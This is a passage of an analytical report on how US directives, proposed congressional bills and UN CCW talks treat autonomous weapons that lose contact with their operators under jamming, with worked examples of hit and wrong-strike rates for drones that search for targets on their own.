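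At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere within a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Tanks looking for cover would probably stop much sooner. Even so, the drones may be unable to tell the formation's tanks from others of the same model, and under the 2023 text, being the same model isn't enough to make tanks a specific target group. The 2012 version didn't define the term. Under the 2023 wording, the swarm should attack only if something still connects each tank to the original group, such as continuous tracking by another drone. Otherwise, the software is selecting new targets. Just Security adds that if the swarm then broke the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

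### Which weapons need senior approval?

Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials must check, among other things, that the weapon will end an attack or get operator input if it can't stay within its limits, and that there are plans to test it against likely enemy countermeasures.

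Some weapons that select their own targets are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the systems target objects rather than people. In 2012 this exemption covered weapons on board crewed platforms and defences for crewed installations. The 2023 version extended it to networked defences located away from the base they protect, and to systems defending uncrewed vehicles.

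In these newer cases, a supervisor is more likely to depend on a remote connection, which jamming could cut. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene before it causes unacceptable damage. A weapon designed this way presumably stays in the same category when the link fails, even though nobody can intervene. The 2012 rule wouldn't have solved this problem because it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons.

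Other weapons are autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how people use them. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can in principle carry out a whole mission without an operator, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still had to approve each attack. If the link failed before that approval, a drone used this way would have to hold its fire. The hardware could still attack, so this safeguard depends on settings and procedures.

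A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if, for example, its algorithms or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from the original's. These reviews could become a burden in a war like Ukraine's, where RUSI estimated that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks. Officials would have to begin four to nine reviews of the same weapon each year if every update counted as a substantial change. Most updates probably wouldn't, but a new way of choosing targets under jamming might.

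The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not let the deputy waive the legal review. The 2023 paragraph on waivers omits that exception, though another section still requires legal reviews. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

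The public can't easily check how the system works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the review process, so it is unclear whether they have approved any weapon to choose targets after losing contact. American policy doesn't prohibit such weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out. A Pentagon official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require this, and its standard is appropriate human judgment.

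### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, Trump gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a yearly review to keep up with advances in AI. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS.

The memorandum contains no specific instruction on lost communications, and its general aims could support different answers. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean fewer or faster reviews. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either with a weapon that is out of contact, so a strict reading would favour weapons that stop when they lose their link. However, the requirement concerns how designers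 build a system and may not apply at every moment of its use.

Another passage requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American troops depend. It was presumably aimed at AI suppliers, but a weapon that can attack only through a company's satellite network has a similar weakness, as Ukrainian crews found when Starshield terminals began to disconnect. The passage could support arguments for more independent communications or for more autonomy on the weapon itself.

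The deadline passed on September 3. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the public cannot tell whether it restores the 2012 rule, relaxes the reviews or leaves both unchanged. The defence committees may know more, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify them of any change within 30 days and explain it. Unless a new version has taken effect, the 2023 text still applies.

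Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Pentagon officials want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and planned to send implementation guidance to the armed forces by December 4, 2026. The officials wrote that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The article doesn't mention a revised directive.

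### Gallego's objections

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump set it. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to attacks on civilians or on American and allied troops. After such an incident, a host country might restrict American bases or flights. An adversary would therefore have a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

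The letter doesn't mention jamming, but if a weapon searches for targets whenever its link fails, an adversary could do what Gallego fears simply by jamming the link. A rule like the one from 2012 would make this harder.

Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had studied this kind of manipulation, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted answers by June 26. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he had received no reply about a week after sending the letter, before the deadline.

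Others were less worried about the revision. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology might be out of date within six months, and that the United States must be able to respond to its adversaries' new capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, expected the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the new text required. But he also wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions to use force into law, which would protect that role from revisions ordered by a president.

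### What Congress might require

Congress has been considering such a law as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on June 10. This version would write the 2023 review process into law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment". Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to send monitoring data to the people in charge and keep records of how they selected targets.

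Most of these requirements are hard to meet without a link. An operator can't supervise a drone that sends nothing back, and a switch to manual control is useless if no command can reach the drone. A law that required these features at every moment could rule out many weapons that attack out of contact, perhaps including ordinary homing missiles, while one that required them only when the link works would add little protection when the link is jammed. Liang's summary doesn't mention a separate rule for lost communications that would resolve this problem.

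Record-keeping would be difficult too. An attack drone's records are destroyed with it when it hits its target, unless it has already transmitted them, which a jammed drone may be unable to do. The committee also wants the Pentagon to collect data on failures and near misses, but if a weapon fails while out of contact, there might be little to collect beyond wreckage and other drones' video.

The Senate text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes much of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's provision as meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced their own proposals. The House version is shorter.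 It requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more details to the department.

Neither version had become law by mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A Senate vote to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 in favour and 46 against, and the Senate has not returned to the bill. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass one before January 3, 2027, both bills expire and Congress has to start again under Democratic control. Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so his language on human supervision would have a good chance of returning.

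### Beyond the United States

The directive binds only the Pentagon. It requires sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through existing export approval procedures. It doesn't govern how a foreign buyer's weapons behave when they lose contact, so a Ukrainian crew flying an American-made Hornet follows Ukraine's rules.

The governments of Israel, Britain, Russia and Ukraine seem to accept some attacks that nobody can call off, judging by weapons such as the Harpy, Brimstone and the V2U. But most of these weapons never depended on a live link, so they are weak evidence of what those governments require when jamming cuts off a weapon that was supposed to stay connected.

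In Australia, the targeting permissions described in the government's 2019 paper could specify what a drone may still attack after losing contact.

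## What would proposed international rules require of a weapon out of contact?

Each government's policy binds only its own forces, but a few treaties already set common rules for weapons that nobody controls any longer. Countries negotiated the oldest, Hague Convention VIII of 1907, after drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had killed hundreds of Chinese civilians. It prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

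### From one hour to 120 days

The 1907 Hague convention on mines doesn't require a communications link to the weapon. At the time, a crew controlled a floating mine mainly by staying close enough to watch it or pick it up. The convention allows this control to end, but requires the mine to become harmless within an hour afterward.

The Ukrainian naval drone at Constanța exploded in June 2026, more than 16 hours after its operators lost contact with it. A radio-controlled boat is probably neither a contact mine nor a torpedo, so the convention doesn't clearly cover it. But a similar one-hour rule would have required the boat to become harmless long before it reached the port.

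The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of naval law by a group of experts, requires torpedoes to sink or become harmless once they have completed their run. This rule is hard to apply to a torpedo like the Mark 48, which can turn and attack again, because a second attack could count as part of the same run. A drone that overshoots a marked truck and circles back presents the same difficulty. A limit on flying time would be easier to apply than a rule about what happens after a miss.

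Landmines have more detailed rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its Amended Protocol II, from 1996, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90 percent of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, and no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

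If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, but only 10 after 120. The backup has to disable at least 99 percent of the mines that failed to destroy themselves:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The same expiry standard applies to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires expiry mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages.

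A drone that lands beside a road and attacks the next vehicle to pass would come close to the protocol's definition of a mine, a munition on or near the ground that explodes because a person or vehicle is present. The fibre-optic drones that Russian crews land beside supply roads don't fit this definition, because a pilot decides when they attack, but an autonomous version might. Thirty days would be a very long time for such a weapon to stay active. If its software wrongly accepted a passing vehicle as a target once every five hours on average, the chance of at least one such error would be 18 percent in an hour and over 99 percent in a day.

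### The expert group's text

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years writing elements for a possible agreement. It adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report is not a treaty and creates no new obligations.

According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on its designers' purpose. Coverage under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, by contrast, depends on how designers intended a weapon to work.

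The chair also explained that a particular formation that people have identified counts as a "specific group of targets", but that a system is autonomous if people choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack. A search for rocket launchers would therefore be covered, even if a person had set the area and the time.

Oddly, the emphasis on capability means that two weapons can do the same thing and be classified differently. Suppose two drones lose their links 250 metres from launchers that their operators have marked, and both finish the attack. One has only target lock, while the other could also have searched for a target by itself. On the chair's reading, only the second is an autonomous weapon.

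The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated December 18, proposes several measures that would affect a jammed weapon. It says states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack by itself, and the number, duration and area of those attacks. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

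The "or" makes human intervention optional, so a drone that nobody can contact would comply if it had a reliable timer. A drone with a remote off switch and no timer would also comply, even though jamming would disable the switch. To cover lost links, the text would have to require at least one mechanism that works without a signal. The draft also gives no maximum time or area, so "timely" could mean seconds or weeks.

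Another provision would stop a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. If an operator approved an attack on one launcher and the drone responded to jamming by searching for any launcher, the software would have changed the mission. But if the operator had approved that search before launch, the drone would arguably still be following its original parameters. Türkiye recorded a similar understanding before the report's adoption, saying that the corresponding paragraph would allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised earlier.

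The text became weaker in the final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on September 3 the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons, because some delegations objected to treaty language and softer wording might have diluted existing obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions.

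The loss of "design and development" matters a good deal for jammed weapons, because designers usually determine what a drone can do after losing contact. A rule on use still binds the commander who launches the drone, but the commander may have no way to add a timer or remove a search mode.

During the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep assurances that only people could change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and that the weapon could be deactivated or neutralised. Neither assurance is on Human Rights Watch's list of what the group cut, which suggests, though only indirectly, that some version of both survived.

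### Two more years

The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. The United States, Russia and Israel had indicated that they would oppose binding rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), and Washington had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. The CCW decides by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

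The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise that gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The result could be a binding protocol, but the mandate doesn't guarantee one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

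Estimates of support for binding rules vary because they count different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, or about 55 percent of its members. At the November conference, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October, though a vote there commits a government to much less than a treaty would.

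Supporters could avoid the veto by writing a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as other states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in the Ottawa Convention. But Russia, one of the two countries using drones under the heaviest jamming, would be unlikely to join.

### Must somebody be able to stop it?

Proposals for a new agreement differ in how much contact they require after launch. A strict rule would require a live link throughout the attack. A less strict one would require people to be able to intervene where feasible. The most permissive would instead accept limits that people set before launch.

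No state or organisation discussed here has proposed wording that clearly requires an unbroken link. Austria came closest when it told a preparatory meeting that humans "must always remain in control", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another unofficial transcript. Taken literally, "always" would include the seconds after a jammer cuts the link, but this was a general statement in a speech. Austria may consider a person to be in control if they have set narrow enough limits on the weapon.

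The ICRC's position fits the second approach, and its demand for self-neutralisation with a backup closely resembles the rules for landmines. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would also ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people, and would restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

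Türkiye accepts limits set beforehand, but said that references to human control should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The American position seems close. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes the United States objecting in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not an existing legal requirement. The United States preferred to spell out existing law and specific measures for applying it. Russia goes further and wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

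In the earlier example, a drone is flying towards a rocket launcher near a village. Suppose its operator has approved a ten-minute search for launchers within a square 2 kilometres on each side in case the link fails. The table shows what each approach would allow if a jammer cut the link at either of two moments, assuming that the drone can select targets and that the attack otherwise complies with the laws of war.

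| Approach | Link fails before the operator marks a launcher | Link fails 250 metres from a marked launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Live link throughout | The drone must not attack | The drone must break off |
| Intervention where feasible, plus the ICRC's other limits | It may search if planners had no feasible way to keep the ability to intervene, and it must neutralise itself afterwards | It may finish the attack |
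| Limits set beforehand, as in the December 2025 draft | It may search within the square for ten minutes | It may finish the attack |
| Each state decides | It may do whatever national rules and existing law allow | It may do whatever national rules and existing law allow |

A live-link rule is the simplest and gives the best protection against a search that goes wrong. Its weakness, shown in the right-hand column, is that breaking off may send a live warhead over the village. It could also rule out ordinary homing missiles. Its supporters could avoid both problems by requiring a link only until a person has chosen the target, as the Pentagon's 2012 rule did for semi-autonomous weapons.

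The second approach depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". An army that bought only weapons without receivers could claim that intervention was never feasible. For the rule to work, states would have to apply it when they design and buy weapons, but the expert group has just removed design and development from its text.

If the operator were hunting trucks instead of a launcher, the ICRC's limits on targets would change the result more than its position on links. A launcher is military by nature, but an ordinary truck becomes a target only while an army is using it, so the ICRC would rule out an autonomous search for such trucks even on a nearly empty road. Many of the vehicles that supply the front in Ukraine are ordinary vans and trucks, which helps explain why militaries would resist this limit. The drone could still attack a launcher with its crew inside, but it could not use the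 shape of a person to find the launcher.

China proposed a much narrower ban in 2022. It would prohibit weapons that combine five features, including a complete absence of human intervention, an inability to distinguish between targets, and no way for anyone to stop them once they have started. The ban would probably not cover a drone that its operator could stop until a jammer cut the link, because the drone was designed to be stopped.

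Specific time limits would make any of these approaches clearer. States have agreed on limits of an hour for drifting mines and 30 days for scattered ones, so they could in principle agree on one for a drone without a link. But a single limit would have to suit very different places. Ten minutes may be too long above a road full of refugees but far too short for a weapon hunting submarines in deep water. Negotiators could set different limits by type of target and surroundings, although each exception would give governments another rule to interpret in their own favour.

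### Could anyone detect a violation?

A rule on lost links is harder to verify than a ban on a type of missile, because inspectors can't see the difference between target lock and target selection. Both may use the same camera, processor and controls. An army could show inspectors a drone that breaks off its attack when it loses contact, then load different software later. The CCW also has no inspectorate to make such visits.

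The chair's emphasis on capability would help only if states agreed on what "capable" meant. If a drone is capable of selecting targets whenever its hardware could run the necessary software, inspectors wouldn't need to read the code. But that definition would cover huge numbers of cheap drones used only for target lock, and few armies at war would accept it. If capability instead depends on the installed software, an update can turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous weapon with no change to its hardware.

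Tests can provide some evidence. If a drone wrongly switches to a new target in a share p of flights when jammed, the chance that n test flights reveal no errors is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A weapon with an error rate of one in 1,000 flights would have a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 flights without an error, so testers would need about 3,000 error-free flights to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was lower. If they repeated this for every new version, and versions changed every six to 12 weeks, they would need 36 to 71 test flights a day. Simulation would reduce the number of real flights, but only for situations that the programmers had thought of. A landmine's timer is much easier to test because it has one task, which doesn't depend on which vehicles are nearby.

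The December draft called for realistic testing, and for a new review of any modification that significantly affected how a weapon chose or attacked targets. Each state would review its own weapons. Other countries would mostly have to trust the results, because the draft only encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the final report required anyone to share source code or training data.

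Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed in 2013 that states keep evidence of human control over each attack and publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators could later use the hash to check that a government had not rewritten its records, and the government would not have to reveal them all in advance.

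The most useful record for a jammed drone might be at the operator's control station, which survives the attack and can store the last image it received, the time the link failed, and any target the operator had marked. If the drone attacked something several minutes after losing contact and the station had no record of a marked target, investigators would have good reason to suspect that the software had chosen the target, though the drone might have been flying to stored coordinates. A hash also can't show that the original record was true, and a government could withhold the recordings of its worst attacks.

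Wreckage is harder for the attacker to withhold. Ukrainian experts were able to read the software of the Molniya from Zaporizhzhia, but a manufacturer can easily prevent this by encrypting it. Evidence from a captured drone also comes from the opposing army, which could have altered it. Some target-lock systems recognise objects too, so a list of the objects that a drone's software recognises doesn't establish what the software does with them.

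Governments have better tools for controlling their own weapons than for checking those of other countries. A drone can be built to run only software with a valid digital signature, so a frontline unit couldn't switch on an unauthorised search mode without the signing key. That would enforce a national rule against local changes, but the government could still sign a prohibited version itself.

Before accepting a drone, an army could also use the procurement contract to require test results from the manufacturer showing how the drone behaves when it loses its link. The UN's disarmament office lists a SIPRI briefing at the March session on this stage of buying weapons, when armies specify how people and machines should interact (UNODA 2026). A contract requirement gives manufacturers a financial reason to comply, which few of the expert group's recommendations do. But wartime crews also buy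 parts directly and modify drones in workshops, and an army won't learn what they install from its contract with the original manufacturer.

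## Does jamming force militaries to let machines choose targets?

Armies are unlikely to accept limits on target selection by software, in a contract or a treaty, if they believe jamming leaves them no alternative. Jamming gives them a strong reason to let software finish an attack that a person has started, but a much weaker reason to let it choose what to attack, except when they are hunting moving targets beyond the reach of a cable-controlled weapon.

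The argument that jamming makes machine target selection necessary runs roughly as follows:

1. Opponents will often cut the links between operators and their weapons.
2. Better communications can't restore enough of those links.
3. Breaking off the attack whenever a link fails is militarily unacceptable.
4. Target lock, which only finishes an attack on an object that an operator has marked, is insufficient.
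5. Therefore weapons must be able to select targets themselves.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A search is worth making only if the software finds the right objects often enough, and attacks the wrong ones rarely enough, to be better than not attacking. The argument leaves out this condition, which is probably the hardest part to establish.

### Horowitz's case for necessity

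Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the war in Ukraine had shown AI-enabled weapons to be both useful and necessary, because electronic warfare can cut remotely piloted drones off from their operators.

The term "AI-enabled weapons" covers even a drone that can only dive onto the truck its pilot has marked, so the sentence supports target lock at least as well as target selection. But elsewhere in the article Horowitz goes further, saying that autonomous weapon systems, which he defines as selecting their own targets, are increasingly critical as the United States prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

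One of Horowitz's examples is a future air-to-air missile that turns on its seeker after launch and picks out an aircraft with image-recognition software. Nobody could overrule it after launch. Another example is a later generation of uncrewed wingmen that a commander has authorised to attack enemy bombers. Horowitz still sees human judgment in both cases, because a commander authorises the use of force beforehand and remains accountable for it. He considers an autonomous tank much harder to justify, because it would meet a wider variety of situations and targets. As a rule of thumb, he says, the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well.

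His evidence that militaries need to let weapons choose targets comes from a land war, but his most convincing examples involve targets in the air. A military truck on a Ukrainian road is easier to confuse with other things than a bomber in the sky is. Someone could therefore accept his case for a war in the Pacific but reject it for a drone searching a road in Ukraine.

### How much contact can an army keep?

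Jamming probably stopped a third to a half of radio-controlled FPV drones on heavily contested parts of the front in 2024 and 2025. Radio links fail less often elsewhere, because small jammers cover little ground. A portable jammer with a radius of 300 metres, the upper end of the range CSIS gives, covers about 0.28 square kilometres, so it would take more than 350 to cover a 10-by-10-kilometre area. Soldiers don't need full coverage, since they can put jammers next to whatever they want to protect, but gaps in coverage often let a pilot get close enough to mark a target.

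A jammer also has to transmit, so an opponent can locate and attack it. Ukrainian crews use Skydio reconnaissance drones to find electronic warfare units, among other targets. Because transmitting is dangerous, Ukraine leaves many of its own radars off until microphones on the ground pick up an aircraft, according to CSIS. A jammer crew can likewise switch on only when a drone approaches, and small jammers are easy to replace. The vulnerability matters more for large, long-range jammers, which need powerful generators and are harder to hide. They are also the most likely to cut a link before the pilot has found a target.

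The sceptics' best evidence that armies can stay in contact with their weapons is the fibre-optic drone. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* calls these drones impervious to jamming, and the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* says that some counter-drone systems have great difficulty detecting them. Supporters of autonomy can reply that the cable is expensive and heavy, and rarely reaches beyond 25 kilometres. Enemy forces also adapt, and *Fiber Optic Drones* describes some recent successes in countering these drones.

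Better radios can help too. Skydio's older X2 drone used fixed frequencies because it was built to American military requirements written in the early 2010s, on the assumption that there would be little electronic warfare. It struggled against Russian jamming in 2022, as the company had warned. Some of the early losses were therefore due more to outdated equipment than to the limits of radio.

In 2024 the American company Shield AI demonstrated its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine. On a test range, it kept working while seven powerful jammers operated at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a battery of Buk air-defence missiles. The aircraft sent back the coordinates for a successful strike by HIMARS, an American rocket system. Software helped the V-BAT navigate without GPS,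 but the strike didn't require a weapon that could select its own target, even though a mobile missile battery far behind the front is the sort of target thought to require one.

This account describes one mission and comes from conversations between CSIS and the manufacturer, so it doesn't establish how often such a link survives. The aircraft is also scarce: Ukraine ordered more than 200, but the company could then build only 120 a year, while Ukrainian factories produced about 2 million drones of all kinds in 2024. A military can probably keep contact on a few valuable long-distance missions, but it is much less likely to do so for thousands of cheap drones flying beyond the reach of a cable.

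### One hundred sorties

An example with invented numbers shows how much target selection might add. Suppose a force sends out 100 drones and 60 lose contact, 40 after an operator has designated a target and 20 before. The other 40 stay connected, and 70 percent of them, or 28, hit their targets. Without onboard guidance, the 60 that lost contact miss.

Target lock lets the 40 drones with a designated target continue. If half of them hit, the total rises by 20 to 48 hits. The force could also let the last 20 drones search for targets. If 30 percent hit a valid target and 10 percent strike something they shouldn't, the search adds 2 wrong strikes and 6 hits, for a total of 54 hits.

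More generally, if C drones stay connected, A lose contact after designation and B lose it before:

valid hits = 0.7·C + 0.5·A + 0.3·B

wrong strikes = 0.1·B

The second formula leaves out mistakes by operators, who also attack wrong targets sometimes. It counts only the strikes that the search adds.

Onboard software adds 26 hits in this example, and 20 of them don't require the machine to choose a target. The force could get the other six with target lock alone by flying about 13 more sorties. It could also get them by using better radios or earlier designation, if 12 of the 20 early failures then happened after an operator had marked a target.

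Breaking off the attack may even save drones. If the 20 drones that lose contact early all return safely and fly again under the same conditions until they are used up, the 100 drones will eventually score 60 hits, six more than with searching, though this takes 125 sorties. Many cheap drones can't navigate home, and the target may have moved before the second attempt. Still, at the front, the main consequence of aborting an attack seems to be delay.

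The result changes if most links fail before designation. The table keeps the same hit rates but varies when contact fails.

| Situation | Connected / fail after designation / fail before | Hits while connected | Added by target lock | Added by search | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 40 / 40 / 20 | 28 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Opponent jams earlier | 40 / 20 / 40 | 28 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
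| Deep strikes on moving targets | 10 / 10 / 80 | 7 | 5 | 24 | 8 |

On the deep strikes, searching raises the total from 12 hits to 36. To get 36 with target lock alone, the force would need 300 sorties instead of 100, using larger and more expensive drones. Many of these drones couldn't carry enough fuel to return. It is much harder here to argue that a military can simply abort and try again.

Opponents can also make conditions at the front line more like those in the middle row by jamming drones earlier, though they need larger jammers. But pilots can now mark targets from further away. CSIS reports that the range at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions.

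The deep-strike row applies only to targets that move. People choose fixed targets, such as refineries and airfields, before launch, so if the link fails on the way, the target has already been chosen. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone used to attack refineries, told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages, with satellite images and a minute-by-minute schedule. Such a mission needs software that can navigate and perhaps recognise a particular building, but not software that chooses what to attack.

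### Does more jamming justify more wrong strikes?

In every row of the table, searching results in one wrong strike for every three valid hits. Heavier jamming increases the number of drones that have to search but doesn't make them more accurate. If a commander considers one wrong strike worse than giving up three valid hits, searching isn't worthwhile at the front or on a deep strike, however many links fail.

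Real decisions are more complicated, because a wrong strike might hit a burnt-out wreck or a family car. Supporters can also point out that a rocket launcher that survives because a drone turned back may fire on a town that night. The strength of this reply depends on how often the drone would have found the launcher if it had kept searching.

The error rate is probably higher far behind the front, where searching would add most, because roads there tend to carry more civilian traffic. If 30 percent of the searching drones on the deep strikes, instead of 10 percent, attacked something they shouldn't, there would be 24 wrong strikes and 24 valid ones.

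The available evidence on recognition software is not encouraging. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could see. Merlin Hipp, the founder of a German company that works with Ukraine, said his model identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty, but that figure is a confidence score from his own demonstration, not accuracy measured in combat.

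Opponents can also make recognition harder. Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, said that Russia painted its aircraft differently and put tyres on top of them after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian air bases. This was meant to confuse software that compares an aircraft with a stored image. In the front-line example, if such measures cut valid hits from 30 percent of searches to 10 percent and left wrong strikes unchanged, searching would add two valid hits and two wrong strikes.

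### What have armies done so far?

Militaries in Ukraine do not commonly let machines choose targets, which suggests that jamming alone does not force them to. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that the two armies had so far used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets that an operator had chosen. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that jamming is forcing AI onto Ukraine's drones but that pilots still fly them manually until the final approach. It adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military. The drone maker behind the reported "Terminator" test in 2024 has not repeated it, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

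Some of this restraint is deliberate. Euromaidan Press' sources said that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, were wary of autonomous weapons, especially if false matches could lead to attacks on their own troops. Iryna Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. Her statement is a little more persuasive because her company sells long-range drones and might profit from more autonomy.

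Ukraine's official policy is less clear. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Ukraine has acknowledged testing such weapons in Crimea, so the prohibition must be narrower than it sounds or allow exceptions.

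Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, removing the operator would reduce human control less than sceptics suppose. But even a hurried operator may notice that the machine has mislabelled a bus as a military truck. Hoskins also said that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. That prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that a particular weapon would help the country survive.

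The limited use of machine target selection is only moderate evidence against the necessity argument, because armies may have been waiting for the technology. CSIS wrote in 2025 that immature technology was the main reason fully autonomous weapons weren't yet on the battlefield. A Ukrainian drone developer with the call sign Walrus told Euromaidan Press that both armies already had the capability but didn't use it widely, and that he expected this to change within 18 months. If the software becomes reliable and armies still limit its use, that would be much stronger evidence that jamming doesn't force them to use it.

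### Would armies want autonomy without jamming?

Jamming is only one of the reasons militaries give for wanting autonomous drones. Independent Australia quotes the Institute for the Study of War, which lists three others: less reliance on human operators, fewer human limits in identifying targets, and faster decisions. It is useful to ask whether each motive would remain without jamming.

| Motive | Would it remain without jamming? | Would target lock be enough? |
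|---|---|---|
| Links that fail near the target | Only where terrain blocks the signal | Mostly |
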